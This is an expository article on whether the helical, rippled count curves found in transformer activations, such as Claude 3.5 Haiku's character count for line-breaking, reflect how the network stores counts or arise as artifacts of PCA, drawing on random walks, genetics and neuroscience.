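# Rippled activation curves in transformers: a property of the model or an artifact of projection?

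## What the rippled curves are and how they are measured

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, represents each piece of its input as a long vector of numbers called activations. To study how a transformer keeps count of something, such as the characters in a line or the position of a word, researchers average the activations for each value of the count and join the averages in order to form a count curve. When plotted along the directions in which it varies most, the curve often winds like a spring, and its coordinates rise and fall as the count increases. Researchers disagree about whether this ripple comes from the way the network computes or the way people analyse it. The best-documented case is a single model that decides where to break a line of text.

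### The line-breaking task

Much of the text that language models train on has lines of a fixed width, such as source code, e-mail archives, chat logs, and judicial rulings. In such text, a newline comes where the next word would overrun the margin. To predict the newline, a model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the line width, and the length of the next word. The input contains none of these directly, because the model receives tokens (words or fragments of words) as ID numbers, which do not indicate how many characters each token has. The model has to learn the lengths of tokens in training and add them up along the line.

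Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed-weight model from Anthropic, does this. They took a corpus of varied prose and replaced its newlines with new ones at the last word boundary within k characters, for k = 15, 20 and so on up to 150. By the third line, Haiku predicts the newlines in the right places with high probability. The most important quantity here is the character count, which they define as the number of characters since the last newline, including the current token.

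Two prompts in the archival version of the paper, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), illustrate the difficulty. The lines hold at most 50 characters, and the last one stops after 42, just before the name of a chemical element. The word "tin" fits, bringing the line to 46 characters, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so in that case the correct next token is a newline.

### From activations to a curve

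At every token a transformer maintains a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. One such vector mixes information about the word, its grammar, the topic and much else with information about the count. Averaging over many tokens that share a count removes most of the rest. If h(x) is the residual stream at token x after some chosen layer, the average for count c is

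μ(c) = the mean of h(x) over all tokens x whose count is c.

For counts from 1 to 150, this gives 150 vectors. The window is the range of counts that the analyst includes. Neuroscientists prepare their recordings in much the same way. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* (2022) describes averaging over trials, or smoothing over time, so that the irregular firing of single neurons does not obscure the pattern. In both fields, the averages leave out how widely the single cases vary.

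The next step is usually centring, which means subtracting the overall mean of the 150 averages from each of them, so that only the differences between counts remain. Principal component analysis (PCA) then computes the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the centred averages. These eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in activation space. The first is the direction along which the averages vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. Each direction's eigenvalue is the variance along it. Truncation means keeping the first few components and discarding the rest. This retains at least as much variance as any other choice of the same number of directions, but the discarded components may still contain something of interest.

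A similarity matrix describes the same curve without any choice of directions. It has one row and one column per count, and the entry for counts i and j is either the inner product μ(i)·μ(j) or the cosine, which is the inner product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. If similarity is high between nearby counts and close to zero between distant ones, the high values form a band along the diagonal, and the similarity is called banded.

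In PCA, the coordinate of count c along component k is √λₖ · uₖ(c), where uₖ is the k-th eigenvector of the matrix of centred inner products, scaled to length one, and λₖ is its eigenvalue. The shape of the curve in a PCA plot therefore depends on the activations only through the similarities between the averages, so explaining the pattern in the similarity matrix also explains the plot.

Centring also affects the matrix of inner products. The centred averages add up to zero, so each row of the matrix does too. A count that is similar to its neighbours must therefore have negative similarity to some other counts, whatever the network does.

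Probes and sparse features are two further instruments that do not start from the averages. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on activations to read out a quantity. Sparse features come from dictionary learning, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) describes as a factorisation of the activations. The method approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its weight at a given token is the feature's activity there. The training uses no labels, so it does not specifically target counts. In the same notes, Chris Olah and Josh Batson point out that networks often represent a continuous quantity with a family of discrete units. Vision models, for instance, have about ten neurons that each respond to curves within some range of orientations, rather than the two neurons one might expect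 for the sine and cosine of the angle.

### What the measurements showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues first tested the simplest possibility, that the network stores the character count along a straight line. A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. A curve that winds around an axis while moving along it also permits a good linear readout, so this result does not establish that the representation is straight.

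They then averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each of the 150 counts and applied PCA. Six components explained 95% of the variance. A straight line would need only one component. If the 150 averages were all equally far apart, any six components would explain only about 4%. The count curve falls between these cases, since it lies in a small subspace but bends a good deal within it. It looks like a helix in components 1 to 3 and makes a more complicated twist in components 4 to 6.

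Sparse features also describe this curve. From a dictionary of ten million features, Gurnee and colleagues picked out ten whose average activity varied smoothly and strongly with the character count. Each is active over its own range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 characters for one and about 45 to 65 for another. The ranges overlap, so two features are active together for most counts. The ranges also widen as the count grows, a pattern familiar from studies of how animals perceive number. When the team rebuilt the activations from these ten features alone and averaged them, the new curve followed the original closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

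A single feature's activity rises once and falls once, within one range, rather than oscillating. A row of these overlapping humps and a winding curve with several oscillations are, in this case, two descriptions of nearly the same data.

Finally, the team trained a classifier with 150 outputs, in effect one probe for each count. Its root-mean-square error was five characters, so the network's own estimate of the count is somewhat imprecise. Six components held 82% of the variance of the 150 probe weight vectors. A plot of each probe's average response to tokens at every count shows the expected bright diagonal, which widens at higher counts, and, more surprisingly, faint bands on either side of it. A probe for a middling count responds most strongly at that count and less as the count moves away, but its response partly recovers further out. The same bands appear in the cosines between the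 average activations, between the probe vectors, and between the directions of the ten features.

Haiku has similar shapes for other quantities. The network starts with an embedding vector for each token. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged these vectors over tokens of the same length, the averages formed a circle with an added oscillation. Probes for the row or column of a table also show the extra bands. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) and *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (T-Tech, 2026) report helix-like count curves in open-weight models.

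### The earlier helix in GPT-2

Winding curves of this kind were known before 2025. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) examines the vectors that GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI, uses to mark each token's position in the prompt. There are 1,024 of these vectors, one for each possible position, and in the small version of the model each has 768 entries. Three principal components hold 90% of the variance, and in them the positions lie along a helix. Yedidia plotted nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, and found a clear helix in eight of them.

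Before Yedidia, one observer had noticed that many individual entries of these vectors look roughly like sine waves when plotted against position, and Lukas Finnveden had noticed a periodic pattern in the cosine similarity between the vectors. Yedidia attributed both observations to the helix. He also warned that PCA selects the three directions that best fit whichever positions the analyst includes. A plot of the first 100 positions therefore has different axes from the full plot and is not an enlargement of one end of it.

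Unlike Haiku's count curve, GPT-2's position vectors are parameters of the model, fixed after training, and plotting them involves no averaging over text. Haiku has to compute its character count again on every line. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes GPT-2's position vectors, which depend only on the tokenization, from features that a model derives from the content of a text.

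### Ripple and ringing

The observations so far include two phenomena with similar names, ripple and ringing. Ripple is the rise and fall of the curve's coordinates along its principal components. As the count goes from 1 to 150, a coordinate rises, falls and perhaps rises again. Ringing is a pattern in the similarity between pairs of counts. As two counts move apart, their similarity drops below its long-distance level and then rises again. The helix in Haiku is an example of ripple, and the faint bands beside the diagonal are an example of ringing. Gurnee and colleagues took the word "ringing" from signal processing, where it means a passing oscillation next to a sharp peak.

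A curve's coordinates can ripple even when its similarity matrix shows no ringing. Gurnee and colleagues give a toy example, a circle of points in 150 dimensions. Each point is a unit vector that is similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to points further away, so the similarity matrix is a band with no rebound outside it. The principal components of this circle are still sines and cosines, so every coordinate is a wave. When all the components are included, the waves' contributions to similarity cancel outside the band.

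Truncation upsets the cancellation. Suppose that an analyst keeps the top five eigenvectors of the similarity matrix: a constant, a sine and cosine that go through one cycle around the circle, and a sine and cosine that go through two. If the band is narrow, the five have nearly equal weight. Treating the weights as exactly equal, the cosine similarity of two points at an angle θ from each other is

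(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

This similarity equals 1 when the points coincide, falls to −0.25 when they are about 104 degrees apart, and rises back to 0.2 when they are on opposite sides of the circle. The original vectors had a similarity of zero in the last two cases.

The rebound, rather than the negative value, is the sign of ringing, because centring alone makes some similarities negative. Each row of centred similarities sums to zero, so a row with positive values must also include negative ones. Centring the full circle without truncating it gives distant points a slightly negative similarity, but it is the same at all long distances, so there is no ringing.

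### Three meanings of "artifact"

People who call the ripples an artifact can have quite different complaints in mind, and evidence against one complaint may leave another untouched.

One complaint is that PCA itself creates the ripples. The standard example is a random walk, a path that takes each step in a random direction and has no periodic structure. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows that, in a space of many dimensions, the walk's coordinate along the k-th principal component is a cosine that completes k half-cycles over the length of the walk. Plotting two of these coordinates against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the looping figure traced by two sine waves. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), which applies PCA to networks that learned nuclear physics, summarises Shinn's work on such "phantom oscillations", which can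 arise from noise, smoothness over time or space, or small shifts between observations. Each component typically has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies hold more of the variance. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) accepts the turning points in its PCA plots as meaningful only because an independent measure, the loss on unfamiliar data, followed the same trend.

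Projecting a vector onto a direction cannot put a wave into it. If the averages rise and fall along component 3, the average activations in the network really do rise and fall along that direction. The analyst chooses the direction after looking at the data and, when truncating the vectors, also removes whatever would have cancelled the wave. Ripples can therefore fairly be called artifacts of the analysis in two cases. In the first, ringing appears in the truncated vectors but not in the full ones. In the second, chance has picked out the directions, and the ripple would not return along them in a fresh sample of text.

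A milder objection accepts that the structure is there but holds that any smooth code would show it. In the toy circle, the principal components are the same sines and cosines whatever the exact profile of the band, and only their weights change. Finding waves therefore shows that similarity depends on distance, as one would expect in almost any sensible representation of a count, but reveals little about the algorithm. A generic structure can still play a part in the computation. Gurnee and colleagues describe the ringing as a natural result of fitting the desired similarities into few dimensions, but on their account the network itself has to economise on dimensions, before any analyst runs PCA. Much of the later disagreement is over whether the researcher discards the dimensions or the network never used them, since the mathematics of truncation is the same either way.

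The remaining objection is that the structure exists but the model does not use it. A trained network can contain regularities that no later layer uses. Engels and colleagues cite an example from work by Hanna and others on GPT-2, where the representations of the numbers from 0 to 100 form a U-shape that turned out to play no causal role. A plot of activations cannot show whether the model uses a structure. That requires an intervention that targets the specific feature in question. Gurnee and colleagues changed Haiku's line breaks by editing activations inside the six-dimensional subspace, which is evidence that the network uses the curve. But an edit that moves the whole count from one value to another alters all its waves at once, so the result leaves open whether the oscillations matter or only the order and spacing of the points along the curve.

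## The case that the waves come from the analysis

The sceptical explanation of the ripples requires only that the network represent neighbouring counts with similar activations. PCA turns data with this kind of similarity into a series of waves, whether the data come from a language model, a population of birds or a random number generator. Statisticians, geneticists and neuroscientists have each found this effect in their own data. None of them wrote about count curves in transformers, so the case that the ripples are an artifact relies on results about other kinds of data.

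### Why PCA returns cosines

The ripples have the shape of the eigenvectors uₖ of the similarity matrix. If the similarity between two counts is a function s(m) of only the gap m between them, the matrix is constant along each diagonal, which makes it a Toeplitz matrix.

Multiplying a list of numbers by such a matrix replaces each number with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours, where nearer neighbours have more weight. In effect, the multiplication blurs the list. An eigenvector is a list that keeps its shape under the blur and changes only in size. Most shapes do not survive, since a spike spreads out and a step becomes a ramp. A wave does survive, because

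cos(ω(c − m)) + cos(ω(c + m)) = 2 cos(ωm) · cos(ωc).

The two neighbours at gap m, one on each side, add up to a multiple of the original wave. Summing over all gaps returns the same wave, multiplied by

λ(ω) = s(0) + 2 s(1) cos ω + 2 s(2) cos 2ω + …

This factor is the eigenvalue, which gives the variance along that component. It is large for slow waves, because all the neighbours within the band have nearly the same value, and small for fast waves, because crests and troughs within the band cancel. PCA sorts components by variance, so the slow waves come first. As in the toy circle, the exact profile of the similarity changes the variances but has little effect on the waves.

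The identity needs neighbours on both sides, so it fails near the ends of a window. The ends also limit which frequencies fit. For a window of n counts, the eigenvectors come close to

uₖ(c) ≈ √(2/n) · cos(πk(c − ½)/n), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

which means that the k-th component completes k half-cycles between the first count and the last. Novembre and Stephens, in *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, list the conditions. Sinusoids closely approximate the eigenvectors of any large Toeplitz matrix, and when similarity decays exponentially with distance, the eigenvectors are approximately these cosines. If the points lie evenly around a circle instead of along a line, the waves are exact and go through whole cycles.

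The half-cycles can also be explained without the algebra. The first component spreads the counts as widely as possible along one axis. On a curve that never returns to its start, it does this by putting low counts at one end and high counts at the other, which takes half a cycle. The second component must be uncorrelated with the first but should still vary slowly, since slow variation accounts for the most variance. It therefore contrasts the middle of the window with both ends. The third must be uncorrelated with both, which requires one more change of sign, and so on.

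### An arch, a loop and a helix

Let θ run from 0 to π over the window, so that the first two coordinates are proportional to cos θ and cos 2θ. Because cos 2θ = 2 cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, the arch that appears in many PCA plots. Plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped cubic, and other pairs give looping Lissajous figures.

In three dimensions, the same cosines make something like a helix. As the curve moves along the first axis from one end to the other, it winds around that axis about one and a quarter times, because its second and third coordinates are cos 2θ and cos 3θ. A sceptic can therefore get something like Haiku's helix from the formula above without assuming anything about line-breaking.

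### Paths with nothing to find

A random walk is a useful test because it has no structure beyond the order of its steps. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* derives the principal components of such a walk. In a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, independent steps are almost perpendicular. The squared distance between two points on the walk is therefore roughly proportional to the number of steps between them, so points close in time are close in space.

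The derivation runs backwards from positions to steps. Subtracting each position from the next recovers the steps, and combining this operation with its transpose gives a matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side. Up to sign, that is the discrete version of a second derivative. Sines and cosines are proportional to their own second derivatives, and for a wave with k half-cycles the constant of proportionality grows as k². The similarity matrix of the walk is the inverse of this matrix (apart from centring), so the waves stay the same and the variance falls as 1/k². The share of the k-th component is

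ρₖ = 6 / (π²k²).

By this formula, the first component of a random walk captures about 61% of the variance, and the first six capture about 91%. The first six components of Haiku's count curve capture 95%, which is only slightly more. The curve's low dimension is therefore weak evidence that the network has arranged the counts in any special way.

A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted cosines to within mostly less than the width of the plotted lines. The result holds for any distribution of steps with zero mean and finite covariance, as long as the steps spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component captures the drift and the others behave as before. A random process can therefore also produce a curve that moves along a line while rippling around it, as Haiku's does.

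The effect has limits. In an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk in which each step includes a pull towards the origin, similarity fades as the gap between steps grows. Of the random models, this is the closest to a count curve with banded similarity. In simulations of 1,000 steps, a pull of 0.0001 per step left the Lissajous curves almost unchanged, while a pull of 0.1 made them unrecognisable. With a strong pull, similarity extends over only a small fraction of the walk and many components have nearly equal variance, so chance largely decides their order. If the waves come from the analysis, they should therefore be clean only when the band is fairly wide compared with the window, or when there is very little noise.

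The paper also examines two real training runs, in which the path consists of the successive values of a model's parameters. One model was a linear classifier of small images, and the other was ResNet-50-v2, an image network with about 25 million parameters, whose path the experimenters first projected at random into 30,000 dimensions. They applied PCA separately to the first, middle and last 1,500 steps. ResNet's curves strongly resembled those of a random walk, though less so late in training. The network was learning throughout and eventually classified 71% of the validation images correctly, yet the plots gave little sign that its path had a direction, apart from some extra variance along the first component. An analyst therefore cannot use a Lissajous figure alone to distinguish a directed process from a random walk.

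### Votes, genes and neurons

Similar shapes appear in real data that have an underlying order. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied 669 roll calls and 401 representatives from the 2005 United States House of Representatives. They used multidimensional scaling, which places points in a few dimensions so as to preserve the distances between them and is equivalent to PCA when those distances are Euclidean. They measured the distance d between two representatives as roughly the share of votes on which the two disagreed, then converted it to 1 − e^(−d) so that large distances would count for less. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

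To explain them, Diaconis and colleagues modelled legislators as evenly spaced points on a line from 0 to 1. Each bill has a random cut-point, and everyone to the left of it votes one way and everyone to the right the other way. For this model the first two components are close to

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)).

An exact half-cycle and an exact full cycle would have π ≈ 3.14 and 2π ≈ 6.28 in place of 3.67 and 6.39. The two functions form a horseshoe when plotted against each other. The second function groups the legislators at the two extremes together and separates them from those in the middle. An analyst might easily mistake it for a second political dimension, but the model has only one, and no legislator's opinions in it oscillate.

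The curve bends because distances in the model level off as the gap along the line grows. If every distance were proportional to the gap, the method would recover a straight line. Because distances level off, legislators at opposite ends are closer together than they would be on a straight line, and the curve has to bend to fit. The exponential conversion is not essential to this. Diaconis and colleagues report that PCA on the raw votes looks similar, which it should, because a few votes flip from one legislator to the next and each flip is a step along its own axis, perpendicular to all the others. The squared distance is then proportional to the gap, as in a random walk.

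They also mention a more general result from standard theory, which applies because the matrix in their model is "totally positive". The first eigenvector of such a matrix can be taken as steadily increasing, and the second rises and falls once, so plotting one against the other must give a horseshoe. They suggest this may be why the shape is so common. Archaeologists, ecologists and psychologists had each come across it before.

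A sceptic has to concede that the statisticians chose to compress large distances, whereas nobody imposes a compression on Haiku's activations. If two counts 60 characters apart are already about as dissimilar as two counts 100 characters apart, that levelling-off comes from the network itself. The voting example still shows that the bend requires no mechanism beyond the levelling-off.

From the late 1970s, the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues mapped the principal components of human gene frequencies across whole continents and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of particular migrations. Novembre and Stephens simulated a grid of populations exchanging migrants at a constant, uniform rate, with no distinct migration events. In ten independent runs, the first component was always a gradient across the map and the second a gradient at right angles to it. The third was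 typically saddle-shaped and the fourth a mound or a bowl. In about ten of the 45 possible pairs of runs, the gradients even ran in the same direction.

Statistical significance did not distinguish the waves from other patterns. In another simulation, with 50 individuals from a row of 100 populations and 1,000 genetic markers, 12 of at most 49 components passed a significance test at the 5% level. Each of these components described real covariance in the sample, but none had a cause of its own. All 12 arose because neighbouring populations tend to be alike.

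Novembre and Stephens also analyzed real genetic data from greenish warblers, which live in a ring around the Tibetan plateau. The birds do not interbreed where the two ends of the ring meet, so genetically their habitat is a line. In data on 62 genetic markers, the first component followed a bird's position along this line and the second followed its distance from the middle, which produced the usual horseshoe. The third component had no clear relation to geography, and the later ones looked like noise. Simulations with few markers and individuals behaved the same way. For Haiku, averaging over a large amount of text removes most of the noise, so the number of ripples that an analyst can see may partly reflect how much text went into the averages.

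Population geneticists have since begun to correct for the waves. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, built models that combine PCA with a description of how similarity declines over distance, to infer population structure with that effect removed.

The best-known account in neuroscience is Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). Dyer and Kording's commentary on it, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), compares PCA to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow part of a signal and removes the fast part. Just as very different signals can look alike after filtering, very different datasets can have the same leading components. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with an ordinary cloud of points, a mixture of several clusters and the outline of a dinosaur,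 all of which have identical principal components.

Shifts between observations are one of the causes that Shinn identified, and a small example from *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* makes their role easy to follow. Every neuron in a population responds with the same bell-shaped bump z(t), scaled by its own strength aᵢ. All the activity then lies along a single direction, and PCA finds one component. Now suppose that researchers record the neurons in separate sessions, in which the response comes slightly earlier or later by τᵢ. For small shifts, the response of neuron i is

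yᵢ(t) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t) + …

The slope z′(t) of a bump is a wave with one crest and one trough, and the next term in the series adds another turn. PCA returns these derivatives as additional components, even though the neurons all respond with the same bump.

The same mathematics applies to Haiku's ten character-count features, which are also overlapping bumps, but their shifts distinguish one count from another, while the shifts in the neural recordings are an accident of timing. Similar accidental shifts could still affect Haiku's averages. The classifier trained on Haiku's activations was typically off by about five characters. If the network's own estimate varies from token to token in the same way, each average mixes activations that belong to several neighbouring counts. The averaged curve would then be smoother than the underlying one, and some of the similarity between neighbouring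 counts would come from the averaging.

### What a sceptic should expect to find

These results lead to fairly definite predictions about a count curve whose ripples reflect nothing more than neighbouring counts being alike:

- The k-th component has k half-cycles across the window. With counts from 1 to 150, the first six wavelengths are about 300, 150, 100, 75, 60 and 50 characters. They are fractions of the analyst's window, so they should change when the window does.
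- Variance falls steadily as frequency rises. It falls as 1/k² for a random walk, and faster if neighbouring counts are related more smoothly than successive points on a walk. No single frequency stands out with more variance than the slower ones before it.
- The second component plotted against the first is an arch, the third against the first is an S, and higher pairs form loops.
- If similarity depends only on the gap, the turning points fall at fixed fractions of the window. The second component turns at the middle, near 75 characters, and the third at one third and two thirds, near 50 and 100.
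- The components come one at a time, each with half a cycle more than the last. Pairs of components with equal variance and whole cycles would instead suggest that the points lie on a closed circle.
- More text brings out more waves, in order of frequency, without a natural stopping point.
- Artificial data with a similar decline in similarity, such as a random walk or a row of overlapping bumps, produce much the same plots.

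The predicted arches and falling variance are so common that finding them in Haiku adds little support to either side. A network that did use its waves would probably show them too. The wavelengths are more informative, because a period that stayed at, say, 60 characters for every choice of window could not come from the window. Ringing in the full vectors would need further explanation, because a plain band of similarity does not produce it.

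### What the turning points can still reveal

Researchers who study how networks change during training accept most of this argument. They agree that one should expect a Lissajous shape by default and that many people have read too much into such shapes, but they add that the positions of the turning points can still carry information.

The fixed fractions in the list above apply when the data change at an even rate. Otherwise, the half-cycles are shorter where the data change faster. In a training run, the first component can then measure development instead of elapsed time, and the second component tends to turn near the midpoint of the development, which may be far from the midpoint of the run. The stronger idea that successive components divide a run into its stages is still a conjecture, with some supporting examples and an incomplete proof. An analyst also needs evidence from outside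 the PCA plot that a given turning point means something.

The same reasoning applies to Haiku. Its features cover wider ranges at higher counts, so the activations presumably change more slowly there. The half-cycles should then get longer towards the end of the line, and the second component should turn somewhat before 75 characters. An analyst could learn from such a shift that the model distinguishes short lines more finely than long ones, even if PCA is the reason the ripples exist.

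## The case that the waves are how the network stores a count

Gurnee and colleagues accept most of the sceptic's mathematics. They too explain the ringing in Haiku by starting from a banded similarity and discarding its smaller components. But they argue that the network has only a few dimensions available for the character count, so training has already squeezed the 150 counts into a small subspace before any analyst runs PCA. If so, the low-rank cut and the waves it produces are properties of the network.

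### Why a straight line is too short

One way to store a count without waves is to give every count its own perpendicular direction. That would take up 150 dimensions of a residual stream that also has to hold information about words, grammar and topic. It would also handle errors badly, because an estimate off by one character would produce a vector perpendicular to the correct one. Haiku's estimate is typically off by several characters, so neighbouring counts need similar vectors.

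The other way is a straight line, with count c at

v(c) = v(0) + cδu,

where u is a fixed direction of length one and δ is the spacing. Later layers can tell 41 from 42 only if δ is larger than the noise. By the end of a 150-character line, the vector has moved 150 times that distance, so the network must either tolerate very long vectors or accept a small spacing. Long vectors do not help much, because a transformer repeatedly rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Rescaling keeps a vector's direction and discards its length, and the directions of the points on a straight line never span more than 180 degrees. Shared among 150 counts, that is at most about 1.2 degrees per count on average.

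Bending the line makes more room between neighbouring counts. If the counts lie evenly around a circle centred on the origin, neighbours are 2.4 degrees apart. If each count is instead given an angle θ around the circle and represented by six coordinates of equal weight, cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ and sin 3θ, all the vectors still have the same length, but the path is more than twice as long as the circle and neighbours are about 5.2 degrees apart. The fast waves account for most of the separation between neighbours, but the slow waves are also needed, because a curve made only of cos 3θ and sin 3θ would return to the same point every 50 counts.

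On this account, the ripple is useful because it fits a longer curve into the same few dimensions. Chris Olah had suggested something similar in a July 2024 note from Anthropic, which he asked readers to treat as informal. He pointed out that a network may need to distinguish nearby points more sharply than the simplest embedding of a line or circle allows. He warned that the later principal components of such a curve might look like noise but be essential to its geometry.

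Haiku also tracks how many characters remain before the margin. Gurnee and colleagues considered only values below 40 for this quantity, and two components captured 92% of the variance. For the character count, six components captured 95%. They explain the difference by the smaller range, which needs less room. A sceptic would expect the same result, because a band of a given width covers a larger share of a short window, so fewer components have much variance.

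One measurement from Haiku fits the resolution argument less well. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, the linear regression's R² of 0.985 would correspond to a typical error of about 5.3 characters, barely more than the 150-way classifier's error of five at the same layer. A readout along one direction was therefore about as accurate as one that could use the whole curve. The argument could still hold, because a regression can amplify a faint signal that an attention head would have to read through noise and rescaling, and the classifier may be very accurate on most tokens and badly wrong on a few. But the probes alone don't show that the extra dimensions make the count more precise.

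### The best circle in five dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues use the toy circle described earlier to work out what a network should do when it has too few dimensions. For 150 points around a circle, they write the similarities the network would ideally have as a matrix X, whose entry for points i and j is f(i − j), where f is a narrow peak. The columns of the square root of X are 150 vectors with exactly these similarities, but they need up to 150 dimensions.

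The next step is to find the vectors in k dimensions whose similarities come closest to X. If "closest" means the smallest sum of squared differences over all pairs, the answer is to keep the k largest eigenvalues of X and discard the others. The eigenvalues that belong to the circle's sines and cosines are the Fourier coefficients of f, which are the amounts of each frequency needed to build the peak:

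f(m) = a₀ + 2a₁ cos θ + 2a₂ cos 2θ + 2a₃ cos 3θ + …, where θ = 2πm/150.

Suppose, for example, that similarity falls evenly from 1 to 0 as the distance between two points grows from 0 to 20 counts. The first four coefficients are then about 0.133, 0.126, 0.105 and 0.076, and later ones soon become very small. Five dimensions can hold only a₀, a₁ and a₂. With the vectors rescaled to length one, the ringing is slightly weaker than with the equal weights used earlier. The similarity falls to −0.19 for points about 45 counts apart and rises back to 0.15 for points on opposite sides of the circle.

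The construction gives a reason for a network to discard the small coefficients, because no other way of fitting the circle into five dimensions has a smaller squared error. The construction alone cannot show whether the network or the analyst discarded them.

The amount of variance outside the leading components is more informative. In the circle example, the first six components hold about 71% of the variance after centring, compared with 95% in Haiku. If the network had stored a narrow band in full and only PCA had truncated it, we would expect more than 5% of Haiku's variance to lie outside those six components. This is modest evidence that the truncation happens inside the network. Haiku's features cover wider ranges at higher counts, which would raise the share of the first six components, and a random walk reaches 91% with no limit on its dimensions. A more direct test is to look for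 the ringing in the full activations, without PCA truncation.

### Particles on a sphere

The particle simulation does not use PCA. Gurnee and colleagues place 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracts the six points on either side of it in the count and repels all the others. They chose six neighbours to match the typical error of the probes, and joined the ends of the sequence into a circle to avoid edge effects. The points move under these forces, slowed by friction, until they settle into a curve.

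The heatmap of inner products between the settled points shows the expected bright diagonal and two rings beside it. It uses all six coordinates of every point, so the rings cannot come from a projection. They appear because the repulsion pushes distant points apart, but a six-dimensional sphere has too little space for all of them to be far from each other, so the curve folds back towards parts of itself.

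The folding and ringing increase when the zone of attraction is narrower, because the curve can turn more sharply, and when there are more dimensions, because it has more directions in which to turn. With many points and a very narrow zone, the curve starts to resemble a space-filling curve, which winds so much that it passes close to every point of the sphere.

The attraction formula in the appendix of Gurnee and colleagues does not match their text. It makes the attraction between points d places apart proportional to 1 − (d − 1)/2, which is zero for the third neighbour and becomes a repulsion for the fourth, fifth and sixth. Either the formula has a misprint, or the simulation had a narrower zone of attraction than the text describes. The qualitative result would hold in both cases, but the number and strength of the rings depend on the width of the zone.

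When the simulator confines the points to three dimensions, they settle into a closed curve like the seam of a baseball. Gurnee and colleagues compare it with similar-looking curves from *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), which show representations of colours by hue, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century. However, the language-model curves are three-dimensional PCA plots of longer vectors. The sceptic's argument predicts that such plots will wind, so they may resemble the simulated curve for a different reason.

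The simulation shows that ringing does not require PCA, and that a process with no global plan, such as training by small local steps, could produce it. But the experimenter sets the number of dimensions before the points start to move, so we would need separate evidence to tell whether Haiku has a similar limit on dimensions.

### Ringing as interference

Gurnee and colleagues also describe the ringing as interference between features. This idea comes from work on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. An active feature therefore slightly activates the readouts of others.

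Haiku's ten character-count features are a small example. Ten vectors in six dimensions cannot all be perpendicular, and the root-mean-square cosine between different vectors is at least about 0.27. Some of this overlap is useful, because neighbouring features should resemble each other. With unlimited dimensions, the overlap could stop where the features' ranges stop, but having only six widens the diagonal band of the similarity matrix and pushes the remaining overlap onto distant pairs, where it forms the outer stripes.

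Interference is real but has no use. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) define interference weights as connections that exist only because a network's features share space, and that increase its errors or at least don't reduce them. In one experiment, they trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they repeated the training with a different random seed, the useful connections were positive both times, but the interference connections in the two networks were unrelated.

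*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives a clearer case from a trained one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the next-token prediction promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Every time this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Such connections are common and mostly harmless. Removing the least effective 70% of the connections between the model's interpretable components increased the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of prediction error). Transformers therefore tolerate unwanted similarities that arise from lack of space, as the explanation of Haiku's ringing requires.

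If the explanation is right, the ripple gives the network finer resolution, and the ringing is an unwanted side effect. Gurnee and colleagues say that attention can still work despite the extra bands because its softmax, the step that turns scores into weights, suppresses weak matches. So the ringing could be a genuine property of Haiku even if Haiku would do as well or better without it.

### How attention heads bend the line

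The case for a cut inside the network rests both on what would be optimal and on how Haiku builds the curve, which Gurnee and colleagues traced. Attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one, build most of it. Their outputs affect the character count four times as much as those of the MLPs, the other main type of component in a transformer.

A simplified head shows how attention can count characters. At the start of a line, the head puts all its attention on the last newline. Each new token then takes a fixed share α of the attention away from the newline. The newline adds nothing to the head's output, while every other token adds a vector in one fixed direction, with a length proportional to its number of characters. As the line fills up, the output grows along a straight ray. The scheme works for up to 1/α tokens, after which no attention remains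 on the newline.

Haiku's heads in layer 0 work roughly like this, except that each begins to shift its attention away from the newline at a different point. One head attends only to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, and its output there raises the evidence for counts of 5 to 20 and lowers the evidence for counts of 30 to 80. When it no longer attends to the newline at all, it defaults to a count of about 40. It then adjusts that count down if the tokens it attends to have fewer than four characters and up if they have five or more.

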